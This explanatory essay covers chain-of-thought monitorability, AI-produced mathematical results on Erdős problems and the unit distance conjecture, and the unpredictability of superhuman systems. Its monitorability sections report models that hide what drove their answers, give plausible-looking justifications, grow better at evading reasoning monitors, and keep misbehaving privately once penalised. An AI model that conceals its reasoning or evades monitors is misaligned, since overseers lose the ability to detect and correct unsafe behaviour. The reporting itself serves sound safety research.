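| Residue | Accuracy stays the same | Different odd words appear | Rewarding readability costs almost nothing |
| Other pressure | Accuracy falls if the passages carry reasoning | The same kind of drift returns | Removing the pressure brings back ordinary writing |

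Deleting text from a model's reasoning could lower its accuracy even if the words meant nothing, so deletion is not a decisive test. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so even meaningless text gives it more computation before it answers. Davies and Bearman describe such text as scaffolding for internal computation.

Another test is to reword the reasoning, keep its apparent meaning and let the model continue from there. If accuracy falls, the model was probably relying on the exact wording in a way that a reader can't see. But accuracy might fall simply because the model has to continue from text it would not have written. A fair comparison would also reword some ordinary passages and check whether accuracy falls less.

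DeepSeek's language reward reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that R1-Zero's mixing of languages was mostly incidental to its reasoning. If mixing had been a valuable shorthand, forcing the model to give it up should have hurt its mathematics. The slight loss in programming means that mixing may still have been useful as shorthand there. The return to a dominant language in *Cross-lingual Collapse* looks less incidental, because the models moved consistently towards the language in which they had the most practice and probably reasoned best.

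There is also good evidence that other pressures can change the writing. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* (2025) reports an OpenAI study in which penalising a model for what its reasoning revealed changed the text but not the behaviour. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, studied three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one through compression and two for other reasons. They then rewarded reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, a measure of how much the reasoning helps someone predict the output. Monitoring improved for all three.

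The method doesn't require anyone to label good and bad reasoning, and it doesn't train the model against a particular monitor. But it also doesn't directly reward human language. In principle, a private code could carry as much information about the output as an English explanation, so the method might work best alongside a measure of legibility.

Commercial pressure tends to favour short reasoning. Inc. Russia (2026) describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with long reasoning could sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

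### Why GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and stated in *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This differs from legibility, because reasoning written in clear English can still omit a fact that the monitor needs.

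In OpenAI's tests, a monitoring model examines records of Astra's work and answers a question about them, such as whether a hint changed Astra's answer. OpenAI then checks whether the monitor was right. The score, g-mean², is normally the share of true cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of false cases it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% of the true cases and clears 90% of the false ones would score 0.72, while one that flags every case would score 0 because it clears none of the false ones.

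Most of Astra's decline came from shorter reasoning. At the same effort setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length, most of the gap disappeared, but it remained in two of the tests. In one, about patients' opinions on health questions, Astra's answers shifted in response to information that OpenAI had planted, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

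OpenAI found only limited signs of a change in language. In a set of impossible programming tasks, Astra's wording tended to present a workaround as normal program design, while Sol's more plainly described it as bypassing a restriction. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible", but doesn't regard it as clear evidence of deliberate concealment. In a few other tests, Astra's final answers were more open than Sol's about what had influenced them. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a task inside ordinary, unrelated text.

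OpenAI also found that, without written reasoning, Astra could complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. Its architecture may be part of the reason. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that passes information through some of its layers repeatedly and so does more computation before writing each token. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

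OpenAI tested how well its models could control their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. On the particle problem, Astra used the textbook method but wrote it in alternating capital and lowercase letters, as instructed.

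The effect of reinforcement learning on models' ability to control their own reasoning seems to have reversed. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) describes a March 2026 study in which most models controlled less than 10% of their reasoning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) reduced the ability by more than a factor of ten. In OpenAI's Astra, the ability grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had not found the cause when it released the model, but it is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning text directly, and that the architecture was not responsible.

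OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) gave a partial explanation. Better text prediction in base models and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, but it calls the two abilities it measured, which might reduce monitorability, imperfect proxies. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection in some of the tests.

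The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring "in some tests". He expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters. OpenAI's results so far are less bleak, since monitors with access to both reasoning and actions still catch particular kinds of sabotage.

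### When readable reasoning misleads

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that reasoning in human language gives people an imperfect but valuable chance to notice when a system intends to misbehave, and warns that this chance may be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concluded that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

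Giving a monitor more text to read doesn't always help, though. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions, and 51% when given the full reasoning as well. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain the difference. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, so a monitor from another company might have done better.

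Models' written reasoning also leaves out things that affect their answers. Exame describes an April 2025 Anthropic experiment that gave models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. This measure may be too strict, because other researchers have since found that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it.

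Even when the reasoning includes every important step, a reader may not be able to tell which steps are important. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated how much each step influenced the final answer and then tested whether the text alone revealed this. The influential steps were reasonably easy to pick out in wrong answers, perhaps because a visible mistake stands out, but almost impossible to identify in correct ones.

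## Whether language models' new mathematical results contain new ideas

A mathematician reading a correct proof can often identify the step that mattered and say whether anyone had used it before, which automated systems that read reasoning cannot do. This makes mathematics the closest parallel to Go in the work of language models. A model may prove something nobody had proved, use a method nobody had tried, or keep applying a known method for longer than a person would.

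Most of the evidence concerns problems from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands before he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists about 1,200 of them on a website and marks each as open or solved.

In several early cases, the result itself was not new. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had instead found published solutions that Bloom had missed. That Christmas, two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, posted a GPT-5.2 solution to problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

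Ten days later they had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, called it a real increase in capability but noted that people had proved similar results by similar methods.

### A new opening for an old problem

In April 2026, Price gave problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro, which found a proof in about 80 minutes. The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. It concerns the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over every number *a* in the set. For the set of all primes, this sum is about 1.64. In 1966, Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every number in the set is very large, the sum can't be much more than 1. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford had proved the best previous upper limit, about 1.40.

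*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Price, Lichtman and Tao, gives a cleaned-up version of the argument. The argument uses a random process that divides a number *n* by a prime power that divides *n*, then does the same to the result. Each power of a prime *p* that divides *n* is chosen with probability log *p* / log *n*. From 12, the next number is 6 with a probability of 28%, 3 with 28% and 4 with 44%. The probabilities always add up to 1 because the logarithms of a number's prime factors, counted with repetition, add up to the logarithm of the number.

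Every number in such a chain divides the ones before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. Suppose water flows down a great many chains that start from enormous numbers. With the right starting amounts, the flow through each number is almost exactly its score, and the total flow that passes below a large number *x* is almost exactly 1. Each drop passes through at most one member of a primitive set of numbers above *x*, so the scores in that set can't add up to much more than 1.

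The proof's starting point surprised specialists. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard sequence of moves. According to heise online's *Creative solution*, those moves shifted the problem into a continuous setting, whereas the AI runs "consistently stayed in the discrete world". Castelvecchi's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) reports that Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention".

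The ingredients were familiar. Number theorists routinely use the weights log *p*, and the idea of counting each chain once goes back to a short proof from the 1960s. Alexeev and colleagues find a cruder chain implicit in earlier work on primitive sets, which always divides by the largest prime factor and so goes from 12 to 4 to 2 to 1. But nobody had used the better chain on this problem, and Tao suspects that the problem was easier than people thought and that they had "some kind of mental block".

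People also did some of the conceptual work. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof left the link to random processes implicit, and the mathematicians made it explicit and built on it. The method has since given a short new proof of Lichtman's best-known theorem and settled another 1966 conjecture, with more help from GPT models. These later results are stronger evidence of a new idea than a single use of the method would be.

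Patience was not a major reason for GPT-5.4 Pro's result, since the model needed less than an hour and a half and other runs took a similar approach. The model was apparently quite likely to take this approach, though human specialists were very unlikely to try it.

### Points one unit apart

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the much more famous problem of how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

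On a large square grid, each point has four neighbours at the grid spacing but twelve at five times the spacing, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid until that longer distance equals 1 therefore gives more pairs of points at distance 1. Multiples of the spacing with more prime factors that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 give even more pairs. Erdős showed in 1946 that a grid of *n* points can give about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a positive constant. The exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that the same is true for the best possible arrangements.

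The model disproved the unit distance conjecture by constructing arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a simplified proof with separate comments by nine mathematicians. The exponent in its worked example exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the gain over *n* reaches a factor of two only when *n* has around 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Will Sawin of Princeton soon found a better version.

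Erdős's grid points correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. He kept this number system and brought in more and more primes. The model's decisive step was to fix the primes instead and use an endless sequence of larger number systems. The points of these systems form grids in spaces of higher and higher dimension, which the proof then projects onto the plane. Number theorists already knew that suitable sequences exist and had used them to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres.

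Sawin explains why an expert might have given up. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one other number system and take more and more of its points. This gives the same answer as Erdős's grid whichever system one picks, so nothing suggests that moving through a sequence of systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample. He had thought of using larger and larger systems, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts are hard to think through and often fail.

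The nine mathematicians admired the proof but disagreed about how original it was. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas", though he also called it a very "human" proof. Bloom was a little less impressed once he learned that it was a natural, if highly non-trivial, generalisation of the 1946 grid. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one and they had spent as long on it as they spent reading the model's solution. She adds that nobody had a particular reason to ask. Noga Alon points out that many excellent researchers had tried the problem and failed.

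Persistence mattered much more here than for problem 1196. Shankar read the model's written reasoning and found that the model spent most of its effort trying to disprove a conjecture that nearly everyone believed. It went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Bloom thinks such models do best by persevering with approaches that a person would dismiss as not worth the time.

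Some mathematicians have compared their experience to AlphaGo's move 37. Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem* quotes Bartosz Naskręcki, who called GPT-5.4's solution to a problem he had looked after for years his "personal move 37". The model succeeded in one of 11 attempts. But he also said the solution "feels almost human", while Go players said nearly the opposite about the original move. He was surprised that a program could solve the problem at all.

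### How often the models succeed

Famous successes come from attempts at many problems. Quanta Magazine reports that a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom had marked as open. In a January 2026 paper, the team reported solving 4 and finding forgotten solutions to 9 more. In May, another DeepMind team's agent solved 9 of 353, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

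Those lists include many problems that hardly anyone had tried, so Bloom picked out 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a model one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The model has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so a model that has the right idea but can't formalise it scores nothing.

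*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems in this way. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. By 29 October, people and AI systems working under any conditions had solved 17. Many of those solutions came from one OpenAI release that month, so the low score in September measured only one model on one budget and was soon out of date.

The success rate of OpenAI's models is hard to calculate. In August, OpenAI published ten results from Astra with Lean proofs. It admitted that it had failed on other major problems but didn't say how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. For the October release, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups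 of related results. If each group answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, but some of the answers are partial, and OpenAI left out answers it considered insignificant.

### What has happened to the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it released them because a sign error had broken an argument in one and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

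At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among the rest. Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained about the August results.

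Experts have said much less about whether the methods are new, partly because the papers are so hard to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty papers in his own area and thought seven were relevant. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the writing as AI slop. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who could not understand a paper on one of his favourite problems. Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself, because those questions are so specific or contradict what experts believed. That would be a different kind of novelty from a new method, but OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about it.

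People can also disagree about where an idea came from. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Two mathematicians who had been working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the mathematicians are right, the result could be new and correct even though its central idea came from people.

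### How much of this comes from reinforcement learning

Language models' broad knowledge probably explains a good deal of their success with these results. Both of the proofs described above apply tools from one specialism to another, and few people know both fields well. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of the nine commentators on the unit distance proof, credits AI with "encyclopaedic knowledge" that helps it find surprising connections. The base model already has most of that knowledge before reinforcement learning.

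The results also depend on making many attempts and on how people organise them. Price gives each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot, asks it to find mistakes, and repeats this until the proof looks sound. He and Barreto also found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they made the problem seem easier. A model's unusual persistence may therefore come partly from the prompt.

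A formal checker can also guide the search. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs directly in Lean, and in July 2024 it and a companion geometry program reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. DeepMind built AlphaProof by combining a language model with the learning algorithm from AlphaZero. Lean does the job that the rules and the final score do in Go, because it rejects an invalid step immediately and recognises a finished proof with certainty. AlphaProof can therefore try steps that a person would find bizarre.

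AlphaProof is the mathematical system most like AlphaGo Zero, but as far as anyone has reported, the two proofs that most impressed experts did not come from a search like AlphaGo Zero's. GPT-5.4 Pro and OpenAI's internal model wrote those proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. In the unit distance case, the internal model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then used another AI tool to improve the presentation.

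That leaves reinforcement learning itself, whose effect is almost impossible to isolate from outside the companies. The natural test would be to repeat what Yue and colleagues did with open models: give problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro's base model thousands of times, with the same prompt and computing budget, and check every proof. If the base model found the new opening once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning had made the model better at finding an idea it could already produce. It would be more plausible that reinforcement learning led to the discovery if the base model never found the opening in a million attempts.

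Outsiders can't run this test because OpenAI has not released the base model. It also did not publish the prompts for the October results. Comparing successive products doesn't help much, since the companies change the training text and the network's size and design along with the reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's abilities to a combination of pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work. Once a proof is public, later models' training data may include it, so the test needs a base model that finished training before then.

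Even so, reinforcement learning probably contributed something, since small gains in reliability at each step add up over a long proof. Tsimerman's impression was that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed. This could be because the models have learned to make fewer errors and to recover from them, which would be sharpening rather than a new kind of idea. They may instead have learned better judgement about which unusual approaches to pursue, and we can't tell from the published proofs which explanation is right.

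### Whether recombination counts

Sceptics see these results as clever rearrangements of what people had already written. Castelvecchi reports that the systems still mostly reuse techniques from the literature. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the solution to problem 1196 only "reasonably interesting", though he found the unit distance result exciting in itself. He is puzzled that systems with superhuman knowledge and strong reasoning haven't already made big discoveries.

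One could reply that most human mathematics also recombines known ideas. Gowers would have recommended the unit distance proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, if a person had written it. Wood sees the result as a reminder of how often ideas from one field prove powerful in another. Litt mentions famous problems that people solved with a short, clever argument, and mathematicians don't think less of those solutions for using familiar ideas.

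This reply is correct, but it makes the word "recombination" nearly useless, since it would cover both a routine exercise and a great theorem. A better question, which Gowers suggests, is how long a hint an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. Someone without a hint of *k* bits can try all 2^*k* possibilities, so a proof that needs 10 bits of hints would take about 1,000 tries, and one that needs 40 bits would take about a trillion. A surprising hint should also count for more than a routine one.

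Gowers thinks a few hints would get an expert most of the way to solving the unit distance problem. One is to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to him. Another is to generalise the known construction. A third, which came from Sawin, is to use a sequence of growing number systems while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that a related theorem, proved by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would have needed many more hints because it rests on several unexpected ideas. He calls this speculation, and nobody has measured how many hints either result would need.

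On this view, the models' best-known proofs are new but close to what experts could have reached with a hint. A system that can try many approaches quickly has an advantage on such problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that in August, once people knew Astra had proved that a certain kind of group exists, two other models proved it too, in ordinary chat windows. Those models may only have needed someone to ask them the right question.

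Gowers does not expect this limit to last. In May 2026 he bet that AI would soon solve many problems in ways that are hard to dismiss by saying the problems were easier than expected. The October manuscripts may already contain such a proof, but someone will have to understand it before anyone can tell.

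## From novelty to unpredictability

Gowers' hints measure how far a proof is from what an expert would have predicted, and the number needed depends on the expert. Someone who had read the model's rough notes would need none. A second copy of the model, run with the same prompt and the same random numbers, would write the same proof unaided. Unpredictability therefore depends on the predictor's knowledge, tools and time.

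Suppose a system takes each possible action *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and a predictor gives that action a probability of *q*(*a*). The predictor's average surprise, in bits, splits into two parts:

−Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *q*(*a*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*) + Σ *p*(*a*) log₂(*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*))

The first sum after the equals sign measures the system's own randomness, which even a predictor who knows the system perfectly can't remove. The last sum is the KL divergence, which measures how much the predictor's expectations differ from what the system does.

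If AlphaGo was certain to play move 37, the move carried 13.3 bits of surprise for a predictor who gave it a probability of 1 in 10,000, all from the mismatch between the predictor's probabilities and AlphaGo's. For a second copy of AlphaGo, the surprise would have been zero. If a chatbot begins half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Of course", even a perfect predictor averages 1 bit of surprise per reply, all from the randomness of the chatbot's choice. A strategy outside human practice adds to the mismatch only for predictors who rely on human practice.

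Predictability also depends on what we are trying to predict. A system has step predictability if we can foresee its next action, outcome predictability if we can foresee its end result, and failure predictability if we can foresee how it will go wrong. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't tell which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. If they missed the flight, he probably couldn't have predicted whether a wrong turn or a flat tyre would be the cause.

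### Foreseeing the winner but not the moves

The idea that nobody can foresee exactly what a superior mind will do comes from a problem in writing fiction. *Vinge's Law* reprints a passage by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be as intelligent as such a character to know what the character would do.

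Authors can partly get around this by spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, or by putting the tools for solving it into an earlier chapter. Extra time helps most when the character is merely faster than the author, and it should likewise help people most when they are trying to predict a machine that is merely faster than they are.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play at least as well by making those moves. In building a program that played better than they did, its programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its moves "without machine aid". But they knew it would play to win, and the stronger it became, the more confident they could be that it would win.

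*Belief in Intelligence* explains what this confidence consists of. Yudkowsky is too weak at chess to distinguish Kasparov's style from that of a lesser grandmaster, so he would guess the same next move for both in any position. His belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only his forecast of who will win.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* adds an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, yet you would expect a much easier game against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, so your chances get worse. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one picked by chance, so your chances improve. The probabilities for single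 moves leave out your knowledge that Deep Blue chooses all its moves in order to win.

Unpredictable moves don't by themselves show that a player is strong. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, points out that the individual moves of an opponent who plays completely at random are also impossible to predict, and that the result is again easy to foresee because the opponent will lose.

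A program can also be better than another at predicting who will win a game but worse at predicting human players' moves, as AlphaGo Zero's network was when compared with a network trained on human games.

People can be overconfident about an outcome even when they know a system's goal. After AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that AlphaGo seemed to play games that looked evenly matched to people but that it eventually won. He later added in a note that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had at least partly invalidated the piece. He was right about AlphaGo's goal but had overestimated how reliably it would achieve it.

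### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to turn Vinge's point into a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

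The argument works if "predict" means foreseeing every decision in every field, in time to act on it and without a computer's help. If any of those conditions is missing, step 3 fails. A person who runs a copy of the system can predict its decisions without being as smart as it is. And someone who needs a year to work out each decision couldn't replace a system that takes a second.

The proof also doesn't show how many decisions will be surprising. A program could decide exactly as the best human expert would 999 times out of 1,000 and do better the other time. It would be smarter than the expert, who could still predict 99.9% of its decisions. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, so his result is compatible with fairly good forecasts.

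He suggests a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the system and the predictor. This is often plausible, but Leela is a counterexample. Its strongest version matched amateur chess players' moves much more often than its weakest did, so an amateur who guessed "the move I would play" would have predicted the stronger version better. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a less capable system can also be unpredictable if it searches among options that people struggle to handle.

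Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Someone may still be able to settle the question for a particular program. For example, if a chess program checks that each move is legal before playing it, a programmer can show that it will never make an illegal move, however strong it is.

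Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. His proof doesn't establish this, because it concerns the steps a system takes, and safety depends largely on the outcome. He quotes people who think some outcomes are foreseeable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence's values would largely determine what the world would look like, so people could forecast the result by working out those values. Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics would still rule out some outcomes. Neither argument requires predicting individual actions, but Bostrom's requires knowing what the system values.

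### New moves that a predictor can foresee

The third premise of Sutskever's argument was that humans find it hard to foresee what lies outside human practice. This may not be hard with a suitable computer program. Someone who ran a copy of AlphaGo during the match with Lee would have had a good chance of predicting move 37. The copy has to be close, because two superhuman programs can choose different moves, as Leela and Stockfish often did.

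People can also learn to expect a new move, as Go players did with the fifth-line shoulder hit. That move was famous, and players had years to study it. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether chess grandmasters could learn unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero in much less time.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then looked for directions in the activity of the network that corresponded to particular plans, and kept a candidate only if it passed two tests:

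- *It could be taught.* An earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the recommended move less than 20% of the time, had to improve after training on examples of the idea.
- *It was new.* A combination of patterns from AlphaZero's games had to reproduce the idea more accurately than a combination of patterns from human games.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both. For each remaining idea, the researchers chose positions that illustrated it and used AlphaZero's move as the solution.

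Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, close to the top of world chess. Each first solved four puzzles on each of three or four ideas. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and main line of calculation, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
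| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

If the puzzles were equally hard and independent of one another, chance would produce an overall difference this large only a few per cent of the time. But the final puzzles may have been easier. All four players also went through the same procedure, so the gain may partly reflect practice with such puzzles. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle.

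The scores may also underestimate how well the players could predict AlphaZero. In the final phase, they often mentioned its move in their comments and then chose something else, which counted as wrong. They were trying to find the best move, not to guess what AlphaZero would do.

Such ideas can be close to ordinary chess. In one example, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could attack it. In its planned line, the bishop retreated once the pawn had advanced and left a weakness. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the retreat square, but called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the calculation. Players already knew how to provoke a pawn this way. A queen sacrifice later in the line, made for long-term position, was less familiar. The grandmaster who studied this idea solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of the four new ones afterwards.

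The experiment is good evidence that the best players can learn some ideas absent from human games from a few examples. But the researchers had selected ideas that another network could learn quickly, and the players still missed more than half of the moves. AlphaZero may also have ideas that are hard to teach this way, and the selection would have excluded them.

### Ordinary behaviour that nobody can foresee

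Randomness can make a system unpredictable even if everything it does is familiar. Suppose a language model writes a five-paragraph letter and chooses at random among ten ordinary ways to begin each paragraph. There are 100,000 combinations of openings, so even someone who knew all the options and their probabilities would almost never guess the right combination.

In some games, such as poker, playing well requires random choices. Someone with a copy of a player's strategy would know how often the player bluffs with a certain hand, but not whether the player will bluff this time.

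Unpredictability can also come from tiny errors that grow, even when the physics is old and familiar. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* describes two shots that hit a round bumper at very slightly different points. They bounce off at slightly different angles, so they move further apart as they travel. If the next bumper is five times as far away as the combined radius of ball and bumper, each bounce multiplies the error by at least ten. An aiming error of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to at least a centimetre after four bounces.

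A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that the ball still ends up in the hole at the bottom, and nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. Another commenter replied that knowing the probabilities at each bounce is enough to predict that the ball will reach the bottom. Someone who knew only the probabilities of Kasparov's individual moves would be in the same position as a person facing RandomBlue. To predict the result, they would also need to know that Kasparov was trying to win.

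People are hard to predict in detail as well, as the Maia models showed when they missed nearly half of human players' chess moves.

### When longer reasoning narrows the outcome

Length alone makes a path harder to predict. Suppose a predictor is right 95% of the time about each choice a system makes, whatever has happened before. The chance of predicting the whole path is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for 10 choices and 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, for 100. When the aim is to predict the steps, this supports the fourth premise, that longer reasoning adds to unpredictability.

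The final answer can still be nearly certain. A model might work out 17 × 24 by splitting up either number, and it might check the result or start again, but each route gives 408. For a harder multiplication, a predictor may be confident that the answer will be correct without knowing its digits. Whether an outcome is predictable therefore depends on how precisely the predictor has to describe it.

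Reasoning narrows the range of outcomes when it catches and repairs mistakes. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of taking a correct solution off track. Without correction, the chance that the solution is still on track after 100 steps is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If each later step has a 20% chance of repairing the mistake, the chance of being on track settles at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.02), or 91%.

A third commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* points out that a thermostat works in a similar way. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The heating's timing varies because the thermostat responds to whatever would change the temperature.

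Without such correction, an early misreading of a problem can lead to many careful steps towards the wrong answer. An agent that deletes a file may be unable to recover it, even if it notices the mistake. Some tasks, such as planning a business, also have no single right answer for different lines of reasoning to converge on.

### Whether longer reasoning makes errors more variable

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistently models fail. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C. A model that answers B every time has an error made up entirely of bias, while one that switches among A, B and D has a large amount of variance. Total error is the sum of squared bias and variance, and Hägele and colleagues define

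error-incoherence = total variance / total error

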